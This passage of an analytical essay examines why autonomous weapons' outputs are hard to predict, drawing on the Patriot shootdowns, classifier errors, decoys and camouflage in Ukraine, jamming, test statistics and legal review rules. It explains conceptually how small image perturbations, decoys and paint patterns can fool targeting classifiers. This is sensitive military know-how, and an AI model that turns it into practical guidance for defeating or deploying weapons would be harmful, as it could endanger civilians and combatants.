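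The task force criticised the identification system, the poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people and the system worked together, counts 11 engagements by American units. Of these, 18 per cent hit friendly aircraft, which measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake. The danger to each flight was about one in 20,000, based on the number of sorties.

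Scharre's account of the shootdowns as normal accidents is only partly convincing. Nobody could have predicted which aircraft would be hit or when, but people had known about several of the causes for years. Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed classification errors, but developers did not fully fix them and trainers did not teach crews about them. The identification system had also performed badly in exercises. After the shootdowns, Army officers recommended manual operation in a briefing, which Government Executive quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

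Manual approval does not always prevent such mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy jets for cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. Navy investigators, quoted by Task & Purpose, called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident.

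### Trained classifiers

The Patriot's criteria were too broad, but once engineers knew this, they could read and tighten them. A trained neural network has no list of criteria for engineers to read. They can calculate its exact score for any image they have, but they usually lack a shorter description of the network that would let them predict its score for a new one. Ilachinski uses the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers trained it on about 30 million moves by strong players and then had it play itself several million times, but they did not know the rules by which it picked its moves. Ilachinski expected the same problem in weapons that use similar methods.

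A classifier may also fail on data unlike its training data. In training, it can learn to use any feature that reduces errors, even one unrelated to the target. If most training photographs of rocket launchers show sand and most photographs of ordinary trucks show streets, the classifier may treat sand as evidence of a launcher. It could then do well on test photographs from the same collection but badly in a town.

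The score may not reveal the failure, because many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages that must add up to 100. Suppose one trained to recognise only launchers and tanks gives a school bus a raw score of 5 for "launcher" and 1 for "tank". The standard formula converts these scores to about 98 per cent for "launcher", or e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹). This means only that the bus resembles a launcher much more than a tank by the network's measure, because "neither" was not an option. Adding a "neither" class helps, but engineers still have to find training images for everything that might belong in it.

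Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image classifiers labelled images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The same kind of network generally recognised ordinary objects about as well as people did. Image classifiers have improved greatly since then, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often a current weapon would make such mistakes. It does show that a classifier can give a badly wrong label with high confidence, and that people may not be able to guess which images will cause the error.

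Small changes to an image can also alter the result. A simplified classifier might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, measured from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one step on a normal 256-step scale, is invisible to the eye. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.004. If every change happens to push the score upwards, the effects add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 0.4, which is enough to lift an object's score from 0.5 to 0.9, past an attack threshold of 0.8.

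A real network is more complicated, but it often behaves in roughly this way for very small changes, which is why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail on a particular pattern. Engineers can look for this weakness by altering recorded images slightly and checking whether the label changes, or by showing people the highest-scoring mistakes. A mistake that no person would make suggests that the network relies on features people do not use.

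### Learning during operation

The classifiers described so far stop changing once training ends. If a weapon keeps learning, its readings also change its stored instructions.

Suppose a reusable drone accepts vehicles within one metre of a stored length of ten metres. After each match, it moves the stored length a fifth of the way towards the new measurement. It meets vehicles of 9.1, 8.9 and 8.7 metres and accepts all three, which lowers the stored length to about 9.45 metres. By following its update rule, the drone has lowered its minimum from 9 metres to about 8.45, a limit nobody chose, and it will now accept a vehicle of 8.5 metres. A drone that met the same three vehicles in the opposite order would have rejected the first two.

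The example also shows how learning can reinforce mistakes. The drone treats every match as correct because it gets no feedback on whether the vehicle was a target. Reliable feedback is scarce in war, and a munition that destroys itself cannot use it.

Military planners have still wanted machines that learn. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, quote a 2012 US defence research initiative under which autonomous systems "must be adaptive to and/or learn from an ever-changing environment". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had warned earlier that systems that could not learn would repeat their mistakes.

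Most fielded weapons reportedly do not learn during operation, although armed forces rarely publish enough about their software for outsiders to check. Instead, engineers usually train the software, freeze it, and install the same version in every weapon. They can then test that version, legal reviewers know what they are approving, and investigators can reproduce what happened. However, frozen software becomes outdated as the enemy changes its equipment, and if engineers retrain it between missions, they have to test it again.

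A system can adapt without learning. A tracker updates its estimate of a truck's position with each reading, and McFarland's radar raises its threshold when noise increases, but both follow fixed rules. To check whether a weapon has learned, an engineer can reset its short-term memory and replay an old recording. If the output differs from what the weapon produced the first time, its stored instructions may have changed.

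### Systems that react to one another

When two automatic systems react to each other, each one's output affects the other's next reading, so even complete knowledge of one system is not enough to predict what it will do.

Two rival jammers might each set their power as a multiple of the power they detect from the other. If the first uses a multiple of 0.9 and the second 1.1, each full exchange multiplies the power by 0.99, so it slowly falls. If the second uses 1.2 instead, each exchange multiplies the power by 1.08, and at one exchange a second it is ten times as high after half a minute. The first jammer's engineers could not have predicted which would happen from their own design, because the result also depends on the enemy's multiple, which they would not know. Real jammers eventually reach their maximum power, but systems that return fire might cause serious harm before they reach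 any limit.

Scharre compares this danger to automated share trading, where rival programs react to each other at high speed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies in combat have no common authority to pause both their systems.

Friendly weapons can interfere with each other too. Suppose two munitions find the same radar, and each is programmed to turn away if the other claims it. If they send their claims at the same moment, both may turn away and leave the radar untouched. Testing each munition alone would not reveal this fault. Replaying one munition's log may reproduce its output, but engineers have to simulate both to learn how the other would have reacted if the first had behaved differently.

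### Why airliners are predictable enough

Airliners are a good argument against the idea that complexity alone makes a machine too unpredictable to use. Like autonomous weapons, they are complex and full of software, yet passengers reasonably expect them to arrive safely.

One reason is that much of an airliner's automation corrects small disturbances. If a gust lifts the aircraft 20 metres, the autopilot brings it back to its assigned altitude. Nobody can predict every movement of the control surfaces, but the altitude stays within narrow limits. In target selection, a small difference often changes the outcome, as with the three vehicles on the valley road, where a slightly higher score sent the munition to a different vehicle.

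Airliners also fly under familiar conditions, on planned routes, with controllers keeping them apart. Their designers often use separately developed computers for critical functions, so that one programming error is less likely to disable them all. Investigators study accidents, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type. At cruising height, pilots usually have some time to deal with a fault. As Scharre points out, everyone involved in a flight is trying to make it safe, whereas an enemy wants a weapon to fail.

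These advantages can disappear in unusual conditions. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was still flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and automation that was hard to understand.

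A weapon can have some of an airliner's advantages. A ship's defensive gun with simple rules, frozen software and a long record of firings over open sea may be predictable enough for that use. A new searching munition with a trained classifier has a much shorter record, and its makers can collect little data from wartime use because it is rare. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, fewer than the number of flights the world's airlines complete in a minute.

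## Finding what in the surroundings makes exact outputs hard to predict

A weapon's surroundings differ on every flight, even when its software stays the same. A munition that rarely makes a mistake over open sea may make dozens over a town. The surroundings also change after launch, the enemy tries to mislead the weapon's sensors, and the sensors never detect some facts that matter.

### Two kinds of clutter

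For sensors, clutter includes radar echoes from waves, rain and hillsides. Sun-warmed rocks, generators and burning wrecks stand out in infrared. In a camera image, foliage can break up a truck's outline, and a shadow can join two parked cars into one long shape.

More power does not help a radar distinguish a target from ground clutter. Suppose each square metre of ground returns one unit of energy and a parked truck returns 2,000. If the radar cannot separate echoes within a patch 300 metres wide and 15 metres deep, the ground in that patch returns 4,500 units, more than twice as much as the truck. Doubling the power doubles both echoes. A narrower beam would help because it would cover less ground around the truck.

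Clutter may also have misled a drone in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The footage alone does not show whether the software mistook the debris for the vehicle or lost its target for some other reason.

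Clutter in the human sense means people and objects that a sensor may detect well but that the weapon must not attack. It includes civilians, civilian trucks of a model the army also uses, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Article 36 explains that the law protects fighters left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and those who clearly show that they intend to surrender. When in doubt about whether someone is a lawful target, attackers must presume that the person is protected.

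Tests can overlook mistakes of this kind. Suppose ten soldiers are in a field, two of them wounded and unable to fight, and a classifier recognises 95 per cent of soldiers. On average it flags 9.5 soldiers, including 1.9 wounded ones. If the testers labelled every figure as either "soldier" or "civilian", they would count all 9.5 as correct.

### The same classifier at sea and in a town

Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. An army uses it at sea and in a town, with ten real targets in each place. There are 20 other objects at sea and 5,000 in the town.

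| | Sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 10 |
| Other objects | 20 | 5,000 |
| Real targets flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Other objects flagged, on average | 0.2 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 16% |
| Chance of no false alarm | 82% | Practically nil |

At sea, 9.5 out of 9.7 flags are correct, compared with 9.5 out of 59.5 in the town. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms at sea is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. In the town it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion.

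The classifier has the same error rates in both places, but its flags are much less reliable in the town because there are many more objects it could wrongly flag. To match its reliability at sea, where 98 per cent of its flags are correct, it would have to wrongly flag only one object in 25,000 while still finding 95 per cent of the targets.

A commander who knows these rates can predict roughly how many false alarms a flight over the town will produce. If errors are independent, about 95 flights in 100 will produce between 36 and 64. But there are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to pick 50 objects out of 5,000, and the overall rate gives no reason to expect any one set over another. If the munition attacks the first object it flags, and real targets are no more likely than other objects to come into view early, the chance that it hits something other than a target is about 84 per cent, and the commander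 cannot tell whether that will be a delivery van or a school bus.

More detailed test results would narrow this down. For example, they might show that the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of delivery lorries and almost nothing else. If 200 of the 5,000 objects are delivery lorries, the average is still 50 false alarms, but the commander now knows that the danger is greatest near the lorry depot.

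Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting from places with few civilians to a wider range of surroundings. A weapon's good record at sea would then not reliably predict its results elsewhere, even if its software performed as well as before.

A weapon can also kill bystanders in a crowded place without misidentifying anything. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there itself, most likely propane tanks, but it crashed into a wall on the way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which retells the same investigation, adds that the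 drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below.

The account comes largely from Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers found in such drones were its own. If the account is right, the drone may have recognised the tanks correctly, or would have done so had it reached them, but the building in its path determined who died.

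### Changes between launch and strike

A commander's information about an area starts to go out of date as soon as someone collects it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds no civilian vehicles on a road where one arrives, at random, every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none has arrived is 78 per cent after five minutes, 5 per cent after an hour and about one in 400 after two hours. A munition that searches the road for two hours will therefore almost certainly encounter traffic that nobody saw before launch.

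The munition's sensors may detect the new vehicles, which is an advantage over a missile flying to fixed coordinates. But if a vehicle resembles the target profile, the munition could attack it too. The targets also move. A rocket launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour can be more than three kilometres away after five minutes, perhaps parked beside a clinic.

Lawyers have not settled how long an assessment made before launch remains valid, or whether someone must keep it up to date after activation, according to a 2021 SIPRI study cited by Sari. A fixed time limit would be easy to apply but would not suit every setting, because an hour-old survey may be useless on a busy road and still reliable in an empty desert.

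### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy pilots attacked a British carrier group with Exocet anti-ship missiles. They hoped to sink one of Britain's two aircraft carriers, according to *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, an online reconstruction. An Exocet flies towards the expected position of its target, then switches on a radar and homes in on a ship it detects. In the time a missile takes to fly 40 kilometres at 300 metres per second, a ship moving at 20 knots can cover about 1.4 kilometres.

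The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that Britain was using to carry aircraft and supplies. The defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that the British had taken standard protective measures, including firing chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that produces false radar echoes (Hansard, 1983). The missiles failed to find a warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area. The ship later sank with three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters (Hansard, 1982).

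The chaff's role is less clear. The MP who questioned Blaker said a British admiral had told journalists that missiles aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes "were deflected" and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, but Blaker did not repeat that claim. *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, on a website about the frigate HMS Ambuscade, says only that the frigate's chaff "may have diverted the missile away from us and towards" the Atlantic Conveyor. Without a record of what the missiles' radars detected, nobody can be sure whether the chaff diverted them or they simply found the merchant ship first.

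It is debatable whether the Exocet was an autonomous weapon, because the pilots had chosen a group of ships to attack. But the missile's radar and software determined which ship in the area it hit. Neither side chose the outcome, since the pilots wanted to hit a carrier and the British wanted the missiles to miss every ship. Hitting this ship was a mistake from the pilots' point of view, but the attack was not necessarily unlawful, because the ship was carrying military helicopters and stores.

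### Decoys and camouflage

In the sea-and-town example, decoys reduce the share of flags that are right much more than camouflage does. Suppose the enemy puts 20 decoys in the sea, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of them. This adds 16 false alarms, and the share of flags that are right falls from 98 to 37 per cent. If the enemy instead camouflages its ships so that the classifier finds only half of them, the classifier flags five targets and 0.2 other objects, so 96 per cent of its flags are still right.

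In the town, camouflage is more dangerous to civilians. If it leaves the classifier able to find only half the targets there, the classifier flags five targets and the same 50 other objects, and the share of correct flags falls from 16 to 9 per cent. A munition that keeps searching until it finds something to attack is then more likely to hit a civilian vehicle, even though the enemy has done nothing to make civilian vehicles look military.

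Russian forces seem to have tried this kind of camouflage on trucks. In 2026, photographs showed military trucks painted with bold zebra stripes on roads within reach of Ukrainian drones, some of which civilian traffic also uses. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, robotics and AI experts Geert De Cubber and Todd Humphreys think the stripes could make a classifier perform worse because its training images would not include them. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the paint, and a truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared.

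Neither expert measured how well the paint works. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises drone strikes. If so, the stripes may mainly stop the software from pointing out trucks to an operator, who can easily recognise them despite the paint.

Other measures are just as simple. Russia has put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that this made aircraft difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise. Russian forces have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on their bases to attract missiles to bare concrete. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

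Radar decoys are more common. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones with its armed Shahed drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar, so a small foam or wooden aircraft returns a much stronger echo. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more.

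Maurin fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in their success. He says he is proposing that decoys affect automated classifiers and has not observed it. He also expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because engineers can later train software to recognise it. A false-alarm rate measured before the decoy appeared will be too low, and one measured soon afterwards may be too high a few months later.

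*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, is more optimistic about the software. It reports that AI can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, if engineers keep updating it with battlefield data. But it also reports that current systems have trouble tracking camouflaged targets. Both findings can be true if the software copes well with disguises it has trained on and badly with new ones.

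### Jamming

Jamming a drone's radio link leaves its camera working, but more then depends on the drone's software. A drone with target lock keeps going, but its operator can no longer correct it if it has locked on to the wrong object, or call it off when a civilian car approaches.

The jamming may also start too early for the camera to take over. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving ones. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link two kilometres from a target, it has to fly for more than 50 seconds before its camera can recognise anything. CSIS gives a longer range, averaging one kilometre in combat and reaching two kilometres in ideal conditions. The two accounts probably describe different equipment,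 so a commander would need the figure for their own drone.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russian V2U drones select targets independently and that Ukrainian analysts who took some apart found no equipment for communicating with an operator. Without that equipment, the drone has no control link for Ukrainian forces to jam, but Russian operators also cannot call it back if the scene changes.

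### Facts the sensors do not measure

A weapon cannot distinguish between two situations that produce the same sensor readings. Suppose ten identical white vans are on a road, nine carrying patients and one carrying ammunition. If all ten produce the same readings, no amount of training will enable a classifier to identify the one carrying ammunition. The commander would need another sensor, or someone who saw the van being loaded.

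Sometimes the weapon records the relevant fact but its software does not use it. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, Scherer (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon with a squad in Sana'a, Yemen. It mistakes a house for a sniper's nest because snipers in an earlier war had often used similar houses, and it kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have doubted that a sniper was there, because glare from a nearby glass building made it hard to see from that side when patrols usually passed. The weapon's program did not account for the glare.

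In this example a camera might well have recorded the glare, but the software did not connect glare with where a sniper would choose to sit. Engineers could add a rule for this if the soldiers mentioned the problem, but every street has its own facts of this kind, and soldiers often rely on them without thinking to write them down. Local knowledge can also mislead, since a clever sniper might choose that house because nobody would expect it.

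After a mistake, an engineer can check for both problems by giving the recorded sensor data to people who know the area. If they can tell from the recording that the house was an unlikely target, the software failed to use information it had. If they need information that is not in the recording, better software with the same sensors and instructions would not have helped.

### Human error in clutter

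People also make mistakes in cluttered surroundings, and a person with the classifier's error rates would be wrong about 84 per cent of the time in the town too. Supporters of autonomous weapons still need evidence that software makes fewer or less serious mistakes than people do.

The best-known figures from Ukraine mainly measure whether a drone reaches and hits its target, not how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, partly because it removed the need for a skilled pilot and a steady radio link. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent for small attack drones with AI. The starting figures differ so much that the two sources may be measuring different things.

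An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that Ukrainian forces had drones able to find and attack targets by themselves, but did not let them do so because mistakes and false positives were "still way too high". Ukraine has since tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware. The test suggests growing confidence, but does not show how often the system makes mistakes.

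A fair comparison would give people and software the same recordings and the same amount of time, and count both missed targets and false alarms. Suppose operators in the town flag 80 per cent of real targets and 0.1 per cent of other objects. They would find eight targets and raise five false alarms, so 62 per cent of their flags would be right, compared with 16 per cent for the classifier. But at ten seconds per object, one operator would need almost 14 hours to examine everything, and many of the objects would have moved by then. Whether people or software did better would depend on how much time was available and how the army weighed a missed launcher against a destroyed bus.

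The kinds of mistake matter too, because classifiers and people make different ones. A classifier is not affected by fatigue at the end of a long shift, but it can be confused by stripes that may not confuse a person. Software could therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still attack objects that any operator would have recognised as harmless.

Kramer reports another argument, that weapons with AI are safer than unguided bombs and shells, which don't detect what they will hit. This is plausible if both weapons attack the same place. But an artillery crew has little reason to shell a whole district because one enemy truck may be somewhere in it, whereas an army might send a searching munition there to find and hit the truck. Weapons with AI could therefore lead to more strikes in crowded places, and kill more civilians even if each strike were more accurate.

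## Testing a weapon and limiting its use

An army that can't predict a weapon's exact outputs can still make its effects foreseeable enough for some uses. It can measure how often the weapon goes wrong in stated conditions, use it only in those conditions, and limit the harm that the remaining errors can cause.

### From trials to a failure rate

In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for Australia's defence science organisation, Pilling (2015) defines test and evaluation as comparing a system with its requirements through testing. Verification and validation are independent checks that the system meets those requirements and serves its intended purpose. A munition may meet every written requirement and still be unsuitable, for example because the requirements did not include ignoring fuel tankers.

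Suppose testers want to know how often the munition that searches valley roads for rocket launchers would select some other vehicle. They begin by stating its operating conditions, such as daylight, clear weather or mist, rural roads, and only decoys the enemy has already used. They also have to define a trial and a failure. Here, a trial occurs each time a vehicle that is not a launcher comes into view, and a failure occurs when the software selects it.

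A narrow definition of failure can make a weapon seem more reliable than it is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) lists human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure, alongside faults in the machine. Testers who leave out operators' mistakes will report a lower failure rate than soldiers experience.

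Next, the testers sample the conditions. If a fifth of the munition's flights will take place in mist, at least a fifth of the trials should too. Suppose the software wrongly selects 0.1 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 5 per cent in mist. With a fifth of the trials in mist, the overall rate is about 1.1 per cent. In a month when four-fifths of the flights take place in mist, the overall rate rises to about 4 per cent with the same software. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each important condition.

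Finally, they count the failures and report a range for the failure rate. Three failures in 300 trials give an observed rate of 1 per cent, but the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The range is wide because, with only three failures, one more or one fewer would change the observed rate by a third.

### The rule of three

The munition may make no mistakes in its trials and still have a failure rate above zero. Under the statistical rule of three, no failures in n independent trials means that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure to show a rate under 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to show a rate under 0.01 per cent.

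The rule comes from the chance of n trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so when p is about 3/n. A munition that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent therefore means that a munition with this failure rate or a higher one would pass the test at most about one time in 20, not that a munition that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

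If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials to show that the failure rate is under 1 per cent, compared with 300 if none fail. They also cannot keep testing new versions of the software until one passes. If ten versions all have a failure rate of 1 per cent and each gets 300 trials, the chance that at least one version has no failures is about 40 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 trucks that each drive past ten times, and the software always treats the same truck the same way. The testers then have only 30 useful trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent.

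Even a low false-alarm rate per vehicle can be too high for a whole flight. On a flight past 50 other vehicles, the rate per vehicle has to be about 0.02 per cent to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is this low takes 15,000 trials without a false alarm. With ten vehicles on each test flight and one flight a day, the testing would take more than four years.

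### New conditions, new software and simulation

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those the testers sampled. Three hundred trials without a failure on dry roads put no limit on the failure rate in snow. Suppose the software fails only in a situation that occurs by chance once in 10,000 trials. The testers will probably never see it, but an enemy who discovers it can create it on purpose and make the weapon fail almost every time. The ICRC argues that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

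Changing the software also weakens the evidence, because the new version has had no trials. Engineers can recover some of that evidence by running the old recordings through the new version. If the output is the same for all 300 vehicles, the change did not worsen the results for those vehicles. But the recordings come from the route the old version flew, and the new version might have flown a different one. If the engineers also used the recordings to train the new version, good results on them prove little.

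The Department of Defense requires further testing when a weapon's software changes, to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Someone must also monitor whether changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more tests. Before a weapon is fielded, the department requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements conflict to some extent, because each quick correction produces a version that has been tested less.

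Simulation helps with the shortage of trials. A computer can show the software 30,000 simulated vehicles overnight, including rare combinations of weather and traffic, and situations too dangerous to stage. But if the software makes no errors in those 30,000 runs, testers can conclude only that its failure rate inside the simulator is below 0.01 per cent. If the simulator's programmers left out the glare from wet roads, more runs will not reveal a fault that glare causes.

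Testers can check the simulator by repeating their live trials in it. If the live trials produced three false alarms and the simulated ones produce 20, the simulator is inaccurate. Even if the totals agree, the testers should check whether the same vehicles caused the false alarms. Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for showing that none exist, because testers can restage a simulated failure with real vehicles and see whether it recurs.

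### What reviewers require

A legal reviewer has to judge a weapon in its normal or expected use, so the testers' statement of operating conditions matters to the lawyers too. The ICRC holds that reviewers can't make this judgment unless the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. A reviewer may reject a weapon if nobody could direct it at military targets in normal use. In other cases the reviewer can set a condition, such as keeping a munition away from roads with civilian traffic.

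The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another review before fielding. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at each stage. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend, and that if it cannot, it will stop or ask an operator. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new senior review.

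The main weapons exempt from senior review are semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It calls for tests that "provide sufficient confidence" in the weapon, where the 2012 version said "ensure". Scharre, in an annotated copy published by CNAS (2023), calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But officials have to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and outsiders can't check that decision unless they see the test results.

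Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons. It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons.

### The false-alarm formula

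Once testers have measured an error rate, a commander can estimate how many false alarms a search will produce:

expected false alarms = error rate × density of other objects × area searched

In the earlier comparison with the sea, the town had 50 other objects per square kilometre, and a search of 100 square kilometres with an error rate of 1 per cent produced 50 false alarms on average (0.01 × 50 × 100). If the commander cuts the area to two square kilometres, the average falls to one.

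Even one expected false alarm is a lot, so the commander may need to combine several limits. Each row of the table adds a limit to those above it, and the last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Limit | Other objects | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 50 | Almost certain |
| Search only 2 km² | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Choose a place with 5 objects per km² | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
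| Attack only a type of target with a 0.1% error rate | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

The formula assumes that no vehicles arrive during the search. If vehicles keep arriving, the weapon examines more of them the longer it searches. Suppose the two square kilometres contain 100 other vehicles at the start and 60 more arrive every hour. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a ten-minute search produces 1.1 false alarms on average and a two-hour search produces 2.2.

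Not every false alarm leads to a strike. A munition that can destroy only one vehicle makes at most one wrong strike, even if its software would have mistaken 50 vehicles for targets. Limiting the number of munitions therefore limits the damage without making the software more accurate.

The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle. CNAS reports that US forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one bomb can attack a group of targets within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. At the density and error rate in the first row, that area would contain 3.5 other objects and produce 0.035 false alarms on average. The number of false alarms is low largely because the area is small. Without that limit, the 40 munitions could make up to 40 wrong strikes.

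### What the limits cost

A narrow search requires better intelligence. If a rocket launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in 100 square kilometres, a search of two square kilometres has only a 2 per cent chance of including it. An army has to know the launcher's position to within about 800 metres for so small a search to have a good chance of success, and with information that good it may not need a searching munition.

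Moving targets make this harder. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the United States fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch, as CNAS explains. In half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots can reach any point in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. Firing from close enough to halve the flight time cuts that area to a quarter but puts the launching ship in more danger.

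A time limit on a munition's search makes it easier for the enemy to evade. If a radar crew knows that a munition can search for only 20 minutes, they can switch off the radar and wait. The attacker still benefits, because the radar is useless while it is off, but keeping it off for two hours takes six of these munitions in succession instead of one that can stay in the air throughout.

Restricting a weapon to certain kinds of target reduces its usefulness most against an enemy who has few of them. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would exclude objects that become lawful targets through their location or use, such as a hotel where troops are staying for a few nights. An armed group that travels in ordinary pickup trucks would have little to fear from such weapons, and a regular army would have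 a reason to move its supplies in civilian lorries.

Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians would rule out their use in most cities, and an enemy may choose to fight in cities for that reason. An army would then have to use other weapons there or risk more of its own soldiers. How much civilians benefit depends on which other weapons the army uses.

To call off an attack, an operator needs a radio link to the weapon, a view of what is happening, and enough time to act. An enemy can jam the link or use it to locate the operator. In a CNAS report, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, the searching munition that the Pentagon never fielded, but would have added cost and new weaknesses. He also points out that the CBU-105's small munitions attack within seconds of release, so supervising them individually would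 take 40 operators. He warns that requiring real-time supervision everywhere could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons.

According to the ICRC, a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from taking precautions. The law may require a commander to choose another weapon if using it is feasible and it would allow a person to intervene and so reduce harm to civilians. This is a good answer when such a weapon is available, but Work's warning is more convincing when the only alternative is artillery, since nobody can recall a shell after firing it either.

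### The Red Cross proposal

Since May 2021, the ICRC has urged states to turn such limits into binding law. Its current proposal would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people. States could use other autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them. Where that is impossible, the weapons would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

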